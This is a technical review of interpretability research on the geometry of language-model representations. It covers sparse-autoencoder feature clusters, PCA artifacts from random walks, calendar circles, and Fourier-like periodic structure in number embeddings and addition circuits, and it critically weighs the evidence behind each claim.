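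The lobes may also come from the text. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a small autoencoder, with no language model involved, to compress lists showing which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage. At 200 dimensions, the words' vectors clustered into categories such as sports and proper names. The clusters form because words such as "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, so giving them similar vectors lets each help to reconstruct the other. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and returned when training penalised large weights.

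However, features that fire together need not have similar decoder vectors. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that, even with perfect reconstruction, two features can always fire together and have decoder vectors at right angles, or share a decoder vector and never fire together.

*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), a study of models trained on gene activity in single cells, comes close to the second case. In it, 4,608 features in 1,152 dimensions formed clear groups by firing pattern, but maps of their decoder vectors showed no structure. Vectors from the same group were only 0.075 standard deviations more alike than vectors from different groups. Researchers therefore can't assume that lobes found in particular models and autoencoders will appear in others.

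### The shape of the whole cloud

At the largest scale, Li and colleagues ran principal component analysis on the decoder vectors and plotted the variance along each component, from largest to smallest. On logarithmic axes, the first 100 variances fell roughly on a straight line, which is the sign of a power law. The slope was −0.47 at layer 12, compared with −0.24 at layer 0 and −0.25 at layer 24. Li and colleagues suggest that the middle layers may compress information into fewer directions.

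With a slope of −0.47, the variance along the hundredth component is about a ninth of that along the first. Many other curves look nearly straight over such a short range, so the evidence is better for a gradual decline than for a power law in particular.

The baseline was a cloud of random points spread equally in every direction. Rejecting that baseline shows only that the decoder vectors are spread unevenly, which is unsurprising because they have to reconstruct activations that vary more in some directions than in others. However, Li and colleagues found the power law much less prominent in the activations, so the shape of the activations does not fully explain the shape of the feature cloud.

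They also measured how clumped the cloud is, this time comparing it with a Gaussian cloud that has the same variances. This is a better null because it already includes the stretched shape. The features were strongly clumped, especially in the middle layers. But they estimated the real cloud's entropy from distances between neighbouring points and calculated the Gaussian's from a formula, so any bias in the estimate counts as clumping. Running the same estimator on random Gaussian points would remove this problem.

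A more demanding control is an autoencoder trained in the same way on an untrained network. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, used a public set of autoencoders trained on SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, and on a copy of it with random weights. They measured how unevenly the decoder vectors crowd together, not the power law. Their score is based on the least interference from other features that a linear readout can achieve, and it equals 1 when the crowding is perfectly even.

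Random vectors scored between 1.0000 and 1.0005, so a score near 1 is not evidence of learning, although researchers had taken it as a sign that training finds efficient arrangements. The autoencoders for the random copy scored between 1.0038 and 1.0065, and those for the trained model scored higher at all ten layers. Most of the unevenness in this model therefore came from what the network had learned, and little came from fitting the autoencoders. This result is based on a single pair of networks.

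### Whether the positions matter

Superposition is the usual explanation for how networks represent more features than they have dimensions. It holds that the features have nearly perpendicular directions, and in its simplest version, it doesn't matter which feature gets which direction. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that this leaves out something important. If a researcher knew what every feature meant and when it fired, but placed the feature vectors at random, the resulting activation space would, according to the essay, contain less information and be less useful to a model.

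The essay's main example is that features for the days of the week lie on a circle in calendar order. It also cites the rich neighbourhoods in maps of features, and how a feature from a small dictionary splits into several related ones in a larger dictionary. The essay suggests that much more structure of this kind probably exists, and that researchers noticed circles first because they are easy to see in a flat plot.

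In a comment under *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, one of the researchers who found the circles said that the team had inspected 500 plots from GPT-2 and about 2,000 clusters of features from Mistral-7B, and that in Mistral only the days and months looked clearly interesting. This counts against the idea that such shapes are everywhere, at least where this method would find them, but it doesn't mean the circles are accidental.

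Another commenter objected that the correlations between features already determine their positions, apart from a rotation of the whole space. This is true if "correlations" means the cosines between vectors, but Suvorikova and colleagues proved that how often features fire together doesn't determine their positions, even with a complete record of firing.

The essay itself warns that a powerful method can find structure that comes from the data but that the model can't use. Experiments that change activations can test whether the model uses it. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) built 32 directions from pairs of opposites, such as beautiful and ugly or soft and hard. They added one direction to the activations for a word and asked the model to rate the word on the other scales. Those ratings also moved, roughly in proportion to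 the cosine between the added direction and the direction for each scale.

This is good evidence that angles affect behaviour, although the directions were built from chosen words and are not autoencoder features. It doesn't show that the model benefits from the arrangement, because adding a vector that points partly towards "soft" moves the activation towards "soft" regardless of why the vector points that way.

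The link between position and effect looks weaker for autoencoder features. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, studied the model and layer where the lobes were found, using larger dictionaries. They removed one feature at a time in many contexts and recorded the change in the model's output scores. Few features pushed the output in a consistent direction, because the effect depends on how the later layers process the change. Suvorikova and colleagues also show that two features at right angles can have the same effect on the output.

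*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) compared features that affect the output with matched controls and found no difference in their average cosine with other features. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that a decoder vector can be in the right place for a concept while its feature almost never fires. The model may still use large regions such as lobes, since none of these studies tested a lobe as a whole.

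A direct test would have to scramble the vectors' positions, retrain the later layers, and check whether they perform worse or learn more slowly than layers retrained on the original arrangement. Retraining is necessary because the later layers have learned to read each feature from its current direction, so moving the vectors alone would break the model even if their positions were arbitrary. Nobody seems to have tried this with the lobes.

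## Circles and waves in plots of principal components

In several language models, the activations for the days of the week lie on a circle in calendar order, as do those for the months. Researchers found these circles with principal component analysis, which can also produce smooth arches and loops from noise alone. To judge the circles, we first need to know which curves the method produces by itself.

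### Cosine waves from a random walk

A random walk is a series of steps in random directions. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) analyzes the principal components of such a walk when the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps. The walk's position along component k follows k half-cycles of a cosine wave over time. Component k accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance, or about 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third.

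Random steps in so many dimensions are almost at right angles to one another. Each position is the sum of the steps taken so far, so the positions after 300 and 500 steps have their first 300 steps in common. If each step has length 1, these shared steps contribute 300 to the inner product of the two positions, and the other 200 contribute almost nothing. In general, the inner product of the positions at times s and t is approximately the smaller of s and t. The table of these inner products is therefore nearly the same for every random walk, and it determines the shape of the waves.

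After subtracting the mean position, the analyst needs the table's eigenvectors, the patterns over time that the table only rescales. The inverse of the table has the same eigenvectors and is easier to work with. Apart from adjustments at the two ends, it replaces each value in a pattern with twice that value minus its two neighbours. This only rescales a cosine wave with k half-cycles over n steps, by a factor of 2 − 2cos(πk/n), or about π²k²/n² for slow waves. The table therefore multiplies the wave by about n²/(π²k²). Since 1/k² summed over all positive whole numbers is π²/6, these factors add up to about n²/6, and each factor's share of the total is about 6/(π²k²).

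If u is the fraction of the walk completed, the first coordinate is proportional to cos(πu) and the second to cos(2πu), which equals 2cos²(πu) − 1. The second coordinate is a quadratic function of the first, so the plot is an arch that forms part of a parabola. The walk seems to head one way, turn smoothly at the halfway point and head back, although every step was random. Other pairs of components give other Lissajous curves, in which the two coordinates are waves of different frequencies. The curve for the second and third components crosses itself, and the middle two-thirds of the walk forms a closed loop.

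Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the waves matched the prediction almost perfectly. They also simulated walks with a pull towards a central point. The waves remained intact under a weak pull but became unrecognisable under a strong one, because each position was then only weakly correlated with those long before it. The waves depend on nearby points in the sequence being similar.

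Researchers often use the same kind of plot to follow a network's parameters during training, and some have noted that the first two components contain most of the variance. Even in a random walk, those two components contain 76%. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein followed ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, through 150,000 training steps. Its curves in the middle of training closely resembled those of a random walk. The main difference was that the first component contained a larger share of the variance, which suggests that the network also drifted steadily in one direction.

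The waves can appear without noise. In 2023, Shinn described "phantom oscillations", waves that principal component analysis finds in data that don't oscillate. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, explain that phantom oscillations arise when signals are smooth in time or space, or when copies of a signal are slightly shifted in time. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (2016) works through the second case. Suppose every neuron produces the same brief pulse with its own small delay. A delayed pulse is roughly the original pulse plus a multiple of its slope. The first component is therefore the pulse, and the second is something like its slope, which is positive on one side of the peak and negative on the other. Further components have more ups and downs, so the set looks like waves of increasing frequency.

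### From an arch to a closed circle

The same mathematics applies to any ordered list whose neighbours resemble each other, even if it is not a time series, such as the days of the week. Suppose Monday to Sunday are seven successive positions in a random walk. In the first two components they form an arch, and a line sweeping around the centre of the plot still meets them in calendar order. A line and a cycle can therefore both produce this order, but the gap between the ends distinguishes them. Sunday is about five times as far from Monday as Tuesday is in this plot, whereas the two distances are equal on an evenly spaced circle.

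A closed circle requires one more condition, that the similarity between two days depends only on how far apart they are, going the shorter way around the week. Sunday and Monday are then as alike as Tuesday and Wednesday. Moving every day forward by one leaves the table of similarities unchanged, so its eigenvectors are waves that fit a whole number of cycles into the week. A sine and a cosine of the same frequency differ only in their starting point, so they have equal eigenvalues and become two components with equal variance. Plotting the pair that completes one cycle per week against each other gives a circle.

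For example, suppose the similarity is 1 for a day with itself, 0.6 for neighbours, 0.3 for days two apart and 0.1 for days three apart. After subtracting the mean, the sine and cosine that complete one cycle per week each account for 36% of the variance. The next pair accounts for 8% each and the last for 6% each. The once-a-week pair accounts for the most variance because similarity falls steadily with distance. In a long random walk, the first component has four times the variance of the second, so comparing the two variances also helps distinguish a cycle from a line.

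A circle of weekdays is therefore evidence that the model treats adjacent days as similar, including Sunday and Monday, but it doesn't by itself show that the model calculates with angles.

### The search through GPT-2 and Mistral

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for features that need more than one dimension. They expected a sparse autoencoder to cover a circle with many similar directions, so they grouped its features by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors. They then reconstructed the activations from each group's features alone and examined the principal components of the result.

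In GPT-2, they divided about 25,000 features into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly 500 of them by eye. They found circles for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B, a different clustering method gave about 2,700 clusters from 65,536 features. They inspected about 2,000 of these and found the weekdays and months again. Nearby settings of this method also produced the weekday cluster.

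The published plots show whichever components look most circular, usually the second and third, because the first tracks how strongly the features fire. The researchers could choose among only a few pairs of components, and seven days placed at random around a circle would fall in calendar order about once in 360 tries. The even spacing is stronger evidence of a circle. The days cluster at the corners of a heptagon and the months at the corners of a dodecagon, whereas an arch would leave a wide gap between its ends. In Mistral, words for winter also fell between December and January, as expected if the months form a closed circle.

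The evidence for a circle of years is weaker. There is no obvious reason for the last year of a century to sit next to the first, and the plot uses the third and fourth components. A smooth line of points can also form a loop in some pairs of components, as the random walk does.

Engels and colleagues then scored the GPT-2 clusters with two measures. The separability index is high when knowing a point's position along one axis helps a lot in predicting its position along the other, however the analyst rotates the axes. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow band across the plot. A ring should have a high separability index and a low mixture index, because it can't be split into two independent features or two features that never occur together.

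The researchers averaged each measure over several pairs of components and ranked the 1,000 clusters by the product of separability and one minus the mixture index. The weekdays ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. Another way of combining the measures ranked them 8th, 12th and 105th, so the months' rank depends heavily on the formula. The measures are meant to detect shapes that need two dimensions, of which the circle is only one. The researchers had also picked out the three clusters by eye before ranking them. They say they may have failed to interpret some of the other high-scoring clusters.

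### Interventions on the circles

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". The prompts covered every starting day with intervals of one to seven days, and every starting month with intervals of one to twelve months.

| Model | Correct on weekdays (of 49) | Correct on months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
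| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Random guessing would get about 7 weekday problems and 12 month problems right. GPT-2 has the calendar circles but can't do calendar arithmetic, so a model can have these circles without using them for that task.

For Mistral and Llama, they reduced the activations at the word for the starting day to five principal components and trained a linear probe to map each day to its place on a circle. They moved the activation to another day's place on that circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the prompts. If the circle represents the starting day, the model's answer should change to match the new starting day.

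In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activation with one from a prompt about the new day. It usually worked better than replacing all five components and leaving the rest alone. The effect faded in later layers because by then the models had copied the starting day to the end of the prompt.

Because the probe was trained to produce a circle, this result is weaker evidence about the circles from the autoencoder. Engels and colleagues therefore repeated the weekday test in Mistral using the plane they had found by clustering autoencoder features, without arithmetic prompts. At layer 8, the model's output for the new answer exceeded its output for the old one by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for a probe trained on the prompts. When they applied both to layer 6, the autoencoder plane still worked (2.32), but the probe had no useful effect.

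These experiments are good evidence that the plane encodes the starting day. They are weaker evidence that the days form a circle, because any arrangement that keeps the seven days apart would allow one to be swapped for another. To test the shape, Engels and colleagues placed the activation at points throughout the disc, including many where no real day lies. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle, as expected if the angle encodes the day. The researchers also found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday, so positions between the days are meaningful too.

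### Circles from word counts

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace the circles to the training text. They use the same co-occurrence score as the WordNet hierarchy study by Nava and Wyart, who are also co-authors here. In English Wikipedia, the score for two months depends mainly on the time between them, so December is about as closely linked to January as April is to May.

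Karkada and colleagues prove that if the table of scores has a cyclic symmetry, the condition for a circle described above, then its leading eigenvectors, and therefore the word vectors, are pairs of sines and cosines. If the scores fall off exponentially with distance, each faster wave is weaker than the one before. The slowest pair forms the circle, and the faster ones add ripples in further dimensions. Vectors computed from 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia have this shape, and so do the activations for months in Google's Gemma 2 2B.

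The theory also covers concepts that don't wrap around. For historical years, it predicts an open curve whose components are waves, much like those of a random walk. The word vectors for 1700 to 2020 follow such curves, with kinks at the two world wars, where Wikipedia's heavy coverage weakens the symmetry. These waves make the year easy to read with a linear probe, because a sum of slow waves can approximate a straight line. A successful probe for the year is therefore not separate evidence that the model has an internal timeline.

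Karkada and colleagues then tested whether the circle depends on text that mentions two months together. Their abstract describes removing all sentences that mention two months, but in the experiment they edited the table of word counts, setting the entry for every pair of months to the value expected by chance. They computed 1,000-dimensional vectors for 25,000 words from the edited table, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. They left "May" out when choosing the plane for this plot because the word often expresses possibility.

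The researchers attribute the survival of the circle to seasonal words. "Ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "beach" does the reverse, so these words place the months around the year even without direct links between the months. When they kept only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, the circle still appeared, this time with "May" included. It did not appear when they used the number words "one" to "seventeen" instead, which shows that the method doesn't produce a calendar from just any set of neighbouring words.

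The experiment used word vectors, and Karkada and colleagues did not retrain a language model on edited text, so their account of Gemma's circle rests on how closely it matches the theory and the word vectors. Even so, their account makes the circles a clear example of a real pattern inherited from text. It is also compatible with the interventions by Engels and colleagues, since a model can learn a circle from word statistics and then use it.

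How a model does the arithmetic is a separate question. *Arithmetic in the wild* (Feucht and colleagues, 2026), which Karkada and colleagues cite, argues that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. If so, the model may get the starting month from the circle and do the addition with its representations of numbers.

### Checking for the artifact

In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei from their numbers of protons and neutrons. The networks learned a vector for each number, and these vectors formed a helix in their first three principal components. Phantom oscillations also produce smooth waves in the principal components of an ordered sequence, and Kitouni and colleagues devoted a section to the possibility that they explain the helix.

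They first showed that a network keeps most of its accuracy when it uses only a few components. These components therefore matter for accuracy, but their wave shapes could still be an artifact. The leading components of a smooth sequence hold most of its variance, so they could preserve most of the accuracy even if their shapes had no special meaning.

The researchers also argue that the patterns are richer than phantom oscillations, which have a different frequency in each component, with the slowest first. In one of the leading components, even proton numbers separate from odd ones. Smoothness would keep neighbouring numbers close together, so it can't explain this split, which matches a known tendency of protons and neutrons to form pairs. But the split is not evidence for the helix itself. A helix requires two components with the same frequency, and the researchers fitted theirs to the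 part of the plot that looked most like a helix.

Later experiments give the helix better support. It appeared when the networks learned to predict binding energy, the energy that holds a nucleus together, and not when they learned only other properties. Stretching the fitted helix also changed the predictions in much the same way as a term in a standard formula for binding energy would. But the main argument that the helix is not a phantom oscillation still relies on inspecting the plots. Running the same analysis on equally smooth simulated sequences would show how often a convincing helix appears without physics.

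Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) faced the problem when plotting training in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained small transformers to predict the next value from examples generated by a hidden linear rule. A transformer could do this by memorising the rules in its training set or by learning a general method that works for new rules. With an intermediate number of training rules, a transformer's path through the first two principal components bent towards the general method before turning towards memorisation.

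Carroll and colleagues warn in an appendix that random processes produce Lissajous curves in such plots, so a turning point may be meaningless. Their curves also changed noticeably when they sampled the training run at even intervals instead of combining even and logarithmic spacing. They say they trust the turning point only because it agrees with the networks' error on new rules, which is measured without principal components. For a network trained on 128 rules, that error was lowest at step 14,700 of 150,000 and then rose, as expected if the network was giving up the general method.

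## Periods of 2, 5 and 10 in number representations

Language models' representations of whole numbers also contain waves, but some repeat every two, five or ten numbers, which is too fast for smoothness to explain. Researchers interpret these fast waves as a sign that models learn modular arithmetic, which works with remainders. On a clock, for example, four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock.

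### Finding the periods

Llama 3 has a separate token for each whole number from 0 to 999. For each token, the model stores an embedding, the vector that represents the token before any layer has processed it. If the embeddings have 1,024 entries, each entry gives a list of 1,000 values, one per number. An analyst can treat this list as a signal and use a Fourier transform to find the waves it contains. For a wave of period T, the transform computes

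F = (1/√1000) × the sum over n from 0 to 999 of e(n) exp(−2πin/T)

where e(n) is the embedding of n and the exponential combines a cosine and a sine of period T. If an entry tends to be high for numbers ending in 3 and low for numbers ending in 8, its products with a wave of period 10 add up instead of cancelling. The power at period T is the squared length of F, and a spike is a period with much more power than those around it.

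*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports spikes at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in the embeddings of GPT-2-XL, and similar ones in other models. Period 2 suggests the distinction between odd and even numbers, and period 10 suggests the last digit. Both are remainders, after division by 2 and by 10, and remainders are useful for addition. A network that has the last digits of 15 and 93 can compute that the sum ends in 8 without computing how large it is.

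However, the spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 are not separate findings, because a single pattern can produce all of them. Any pattern that depends only on the last digit repeats every ten numbers, so it is a sum of waves with periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. For example, an entry that is 1 for multiples of ten and 0 for all other numbers has equal power at all five periods. A model's number representations can therefore have a spike at period 2 without distinguishing 3 from 4.

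Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on addition until it got 99.7% of unseen problems right, then removed some of the waves from its layers' outputs. When they removed periods of about ten or less from the attention outputs, accuracy fell to 78.4% and the wrong answers were off by less than 6. When they removed longer periods from the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process every token position separately, accuracy fell to 35.9%. Those answers were typically off by 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still right. This is good evidence that the fine-tuned model works out the rough size and the last digit partly separately, but it doesn't show that every model with spikes does so.

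### Spikes with no model

All four of those researchers later worked on *Convergent Evolution* (2026), which warns against inferring modular arithmetic from spikes. Fu, Zhou and colleagues found the spikes in every system they examined, including GPT-2, Llama 4, DeepSeek-V3, language models with other architectures such as Mamba, and the older word vectors GloVe and FastText. They also found the same spikes when they applied the transform to a list of how often each number occurs in a training corpus, which involves no model.

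The spikes probably arise because people write round numbers more often than others. A list where multiples of ten are more frequent has power at all five periods, and extra weight on multiples of five adds to periods 5 and 2.5. A model that has learned only how common each number is will therefore have the spikes too. Some models may be exceptions, since *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that one open model, OLMo 2 32B, deviates from the usual wave pattern.

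Fu and colleagues trained several networks on the same 10 billion tokens of web text to test whether the spikes come with usable information. One was a Transformer, the architecture of most current language models. Two were recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and update a memory. These were Gated DeltaNet, a recent design, and an LSTM, an older one. For each network, they trained linear probes on the embeddings of numbers to predict each number's remainder after division by T.

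Fu and colleagues trained each probe on nine tenths of the numbers and tested it on the rest, rotating the tenth they left out. They reported Cohen's kappa, (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T), as a percentage, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 100.

| Source of the numbers' vectors | Kappa at period 2 | Kappa at period 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 95 | 78 |
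| LSTM | about 0 | about 0 |
| Frequency of each number in the text | about 0 | about 0 |

A kappa of 85 at period 10 means the probe got the last digit right for about 87% of the held-out numbers. The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the Transformer, yet the LSTM's probe did no better than guessing.

The LSTM is a better comparison than the frequencies, which give the probe only one value per number. Fu and colleagues trained the LSTM with a different optimiser from the one used for the other figures in the table, but this explains little of the gap, because the Transformer still scored 72 at period 10 with the LSTM's optimiser. An LSTM with 4 layers instead of 12 also failed. The LSTM's spectrum closely resembled that of the frequencies, so its embeddings may contain little about numbers beyond how common they are.

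Even the Transformer's results don't point to modular arithmetic in general, because its embeddings separate numbers by last digit and show little sign of other remainders. Its probes were near chance for remainders after division by 3, 7 and 9, which the last digit doesn't reveal. The kappa for division by 4 was 35, which Fu and colleagues call nontrivial, but a probe that could tell only odd numbers from even ones would be right half the time, for a kappa of 33.

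### Why a spike is not enough

Fu and colleagues explain the LSTM's failure with a theorem. Suppose we group the numbers by their remainder when divided by T, so for T = 10 the numbers in each group share a last digit. The total power at period T and its harmonics (T/2, T/3 and so on) equals N, the count of numbers, times the average squared distance between each group's average representation and the overall average. The power therefore measures how far apart the group averages are, but not how much the representations vary within each group.

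If the power is zero, all the groups have the same average, and a fitted logistic regression probe does no better than guessing. Fu and colleagues conclude that the power is necessary for linear decoding. This is true of their probes but not of every linear boundary. For example, suppose three even numbers have the values −1, −1 and 2, and three odd numbers have 1, 1 and −2. Both groups average zero, but a cut at zero classifies four of the six numbers correctly.

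The power is also not sufficient, which matters more for interpreting spikes. Fu and colleagues show this with an embedding that has a single dimension:

e(n) = Ar + Bm, where n = r + mT

For T = 10, r is the last digit and m is the rest of the number, so 347 has r = 7 and m = 34. With A = 5 and B = 0.03, 347 lies at 36.02. Each last digit has its own band, less than 3 wide, and the bands start 5 apart, so a probe can separate them. With B = 21, 347 lies at 749 and the last digits are mixed along the line. A linear classifier can cut a line into at most ten intervals, one for each digit. Each long interval contains nearly equal numbers of all ten digits, so the classifier can't get more than about 11% right. The power at period 10 and its harmonics is the same in both cases, because m has the same average for every last digit.

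A spike has to stand out from its surroundings, so high power alone is not enough. In this example, the power at period 10 is (10A/B)² times the power at neighbouring periods, or 5.7 times when B is 21. The published proof requires B to be above 45, where the ratio is at most 1.2 and there is hardly a spike. At B = 50 the embedding is 5n, an ordinary number line. B = 21 is therefore the better illustration, and it supports the same conclusion.

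The example works because the two terms share one dimension. If each term had its own dimension, a probe could ignore m and use only the last digit. In a real embedding, a probe's success depends on whether there are directions along which the groups differ a lot and the numbers within each group differ little. Fu and colleagues measured the ratio of between-group to within-group variation along the best available direction and found it about a hundred times smaller for the LSTM than for the Transformer.

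### Changing the training text

To see where the decodable last digit comes from, Fu and colleagues retrained the Transformer after removing particular kinds of information. In some versions they replaced numbers in the text, and in others they kept the text unchanged but limited which tokens the network could combine.

| Training condition | Kappa at period 10 |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85 |
| At most 8 numbers visible together | 77 |
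| Windows of 64 tokens | 72 |
| Only one number visible at a time | 45 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40 |
| Numbers swapped for a run of numbers from other documents | 29 |
| Each number replaced by a random draw | about 0 |

The random draws in the last row preserve each number's overall frequency, including those of 50 and 47, but remove every link between a number and its context. The spikes were almost unchanged in this condition, as in all the others, while the probe's accuracy fell to chance. This is strong evidence that frequency alone produces the spikes and that the decodable last digit comes from context.

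No single kind of context accounts for all of the kappa. The swap kept realistic runs of numbers but separated them from the surrounding words, and kappa fell by about two thirds. When only one number was visible at a time, the network could still learn which words go with which numbers, and kappa stayed at about half its original value. This experiment is more informative than shuffling the finished embeddings, which would destroy the spikes and the decodable digits together.

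Training on arithmetic can also make the last digit decodable. When Fu and colleagues trained Transformers from scratch to add numbers of up to nine digits, probes for periods 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect. The tokenizer splits long numbers into three-digit blocks, so the network has to compute each block of the answer modulo 1,000. When every number and every sum fitted into one token, the network never had to do this, and the probes stayed near chance. Some of those networks had spikes at periods unrelated to 2, 5 or 10, and the spectra changed with the optimiser and the random initialisation.

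### A helix for two-digit numbers

Decoding the last digit doesn't show that a model uses it. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested for use by changing activations in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B while the models added two numbers from 0 to 99.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also began with a spectrum, taken from GPT-J's activations after its first layer. Its spike at period 2 was fragile, appearing when they analysed 360 numbers but not when they analysed 361. This must be partly because 361 is odd, so a transform over 361 numbers doesn't include a period of exactly 2. The nearest period it includes captures only about 40% of the power of a pattern that alternates between odd and even numbers. They call the spectrum preliminary and rely on their later tests.

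They propose that the activation for a number a is approximately a fixed matrix times a vector of nine terms: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, and they also call this version with four circles a helix. They chose the periods 2, 5 and 10 from the spectrum, and 100 partly because people write numbers in base ten. They fit the matrix by linear regression, and the formula then predicts an activation for any number, including numbers left out of the fit.

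To test the helix, they ran the model on a problem such as 34 + 25 and replaced the activation at 34 with the helix's prediction for another number, such as 12. If the helix contains the information needed to solve the problem, the score for 37, the answer to 12 + 25, should rise. They compared this rise with the effects of patching in the real activation for 12 and of patching in only its first nine principal components. The table gives the largest average rise at any layer of GPT-J, for addition and five other tasks.

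| Task | Real activation | Nine principal components | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| Remainder of a after division by 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

The helix did better than the principal components on addition, subtraction and remainders, and worse on the other three tasks. A polynomial with nine terms reached only 3.09 on addition, so a smooth curve is not enough. Principal components are a demanding baseline in that they keep the real activation's values along nine directions, whereas the helix substitutes idealised ones. But they follow the directions of greatest variance, which may not be the ones the model uses. The helix's better result on addition therefore shows that it captures something addition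 depends on, though other nine-term descriptions might do better. Kantamneni and Tegmark take the helix's worse results on the other three tasks as a sign that the activations contain more structure.

They also checked for overfitting by fitting the helix to 80% of the numbers and patching with its predictions for the other 20%. The helix still beat the principal components on addition. This is their most persuasive check, because an overfitted formula would have failed on numbers it had never been fitted to.

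In another control, they put the numbers in random order before fitting the helix, and patching with the fitted helix had no useful effect. This rules out that the formula is flexible enough to fit anything. But the test is easy to pass, because nine terms fitted to 100 numbers in random order would capture less than a tenth of the variation. A helix with the numbers in the right order but the wrong periods, such as 3, 7 and 9, would be a closer comparison.

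Finally, removing the helix's directions from the activation impaired GPT-J's addition about as much as removing the whole activation. Together with the patching results, this is strong evidence that GPT-J uses these directions to add.

The evidence about how the model adds is less complete. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that it rotates the circles for a and b to produce circles for a + b, like turning a clock hand. At some layers, a helix for the sum at the last token reproduced the model's behaviour better than 27 principal components did. But Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that combines the two angles, and small networks can learn other algorithms for the same task. The helix for the sum also worked less well in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

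### An addition module in Llama

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, looked for the missing step in Llama 3.1 8B. Several of them work at the interpretability company Goodfire, which summarized the research in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. According to the summary, Llama works out which month is six months after August, for example, by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14 and converting 14 to February. It does the addition in layer 18, with the same neurons it uses for ordinary sums.

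Llama answered every question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% of questions when the answer lay beyond December. Its accuracy shouldn't depend on where the year begins if it moved around the circle of months that Engels and colleagues found. Feucht and colleagues also couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer month at the last token until layers 22 to 25, although the answer was already present in layer 18.

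To find where the sum is represented, they searched for a few directions along which swapping activations between two prompts changes the answer as predicted. They tested these directions on new pairs of prompts. They then transferred activations between tasks, a harder test because they had found the directions for each task separately. When they moved the activation from "six months after August" into an unrelated addition problem, the model tended to answer 14 and never named a month. It gave the predicted sum in more than 60% of cases.

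That figure counts 114 as a success when the prediction is 14, because the model sometimes added 100 for reasons the researchers could only guess at. It is still far above chance, since there are about 200 possible sums. The transfer also worked for questions that Llama got wrong. For "twenty months after October", moving the activation often produced the correct sum of 30, so the mistake came later, in converting 30 to a month.

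Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18's MLP, using a cutoff they chose by eye. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other MLP neurons to zero reduced it only to 86%. The larger drop is therefore unlikely to be a general effect of damaging the layer. For questions about adding up to twelve months, the same two changes reduced accuracy from 81% to 37% and 78%, respectively.

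The evidence that these neurons act on circles comes from their periods. Each neuron's activity rises and falls with the sum, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and its output points along directions that probes had found for the same period. The outputs of neurons that share a period add up to an arrow whose angle gives the sum's remainder when divided by that period. Setting only the two neurons with period 2 to zero shifted probability from the correct answer to its neighbours, as expected if those neurons separate odd sums from even ones.

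The researchers also changed the circles directly. They trained probes on ordinary addition, used them to find the circles in layer 18 during questions about months, and rotated the circles to represent a different sum. On average, the model's answer moved to the month for the new sum. This worked only after they made the circles ten times their natural size, and it largely failed for some prompts, such as "Three months after January". Such large activations may affect the model in ways that normal ones don't. For this reason, Goodfire calls its story "compelling, but incomplete".

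The results for weekdays depend more on choices made after seeing the data. The patching results fitted only if Monday counted as 5. For the rotation experiment, the researchers instead counted Monday as 2, with Saturday as 0, because this gave the most consistent results. They admit that they don't understand how Llama numbers the days. Removing the 28 neurons reduced accuracy on weekdays from 92% to 41%, a result that doesn't depend on the numbering.

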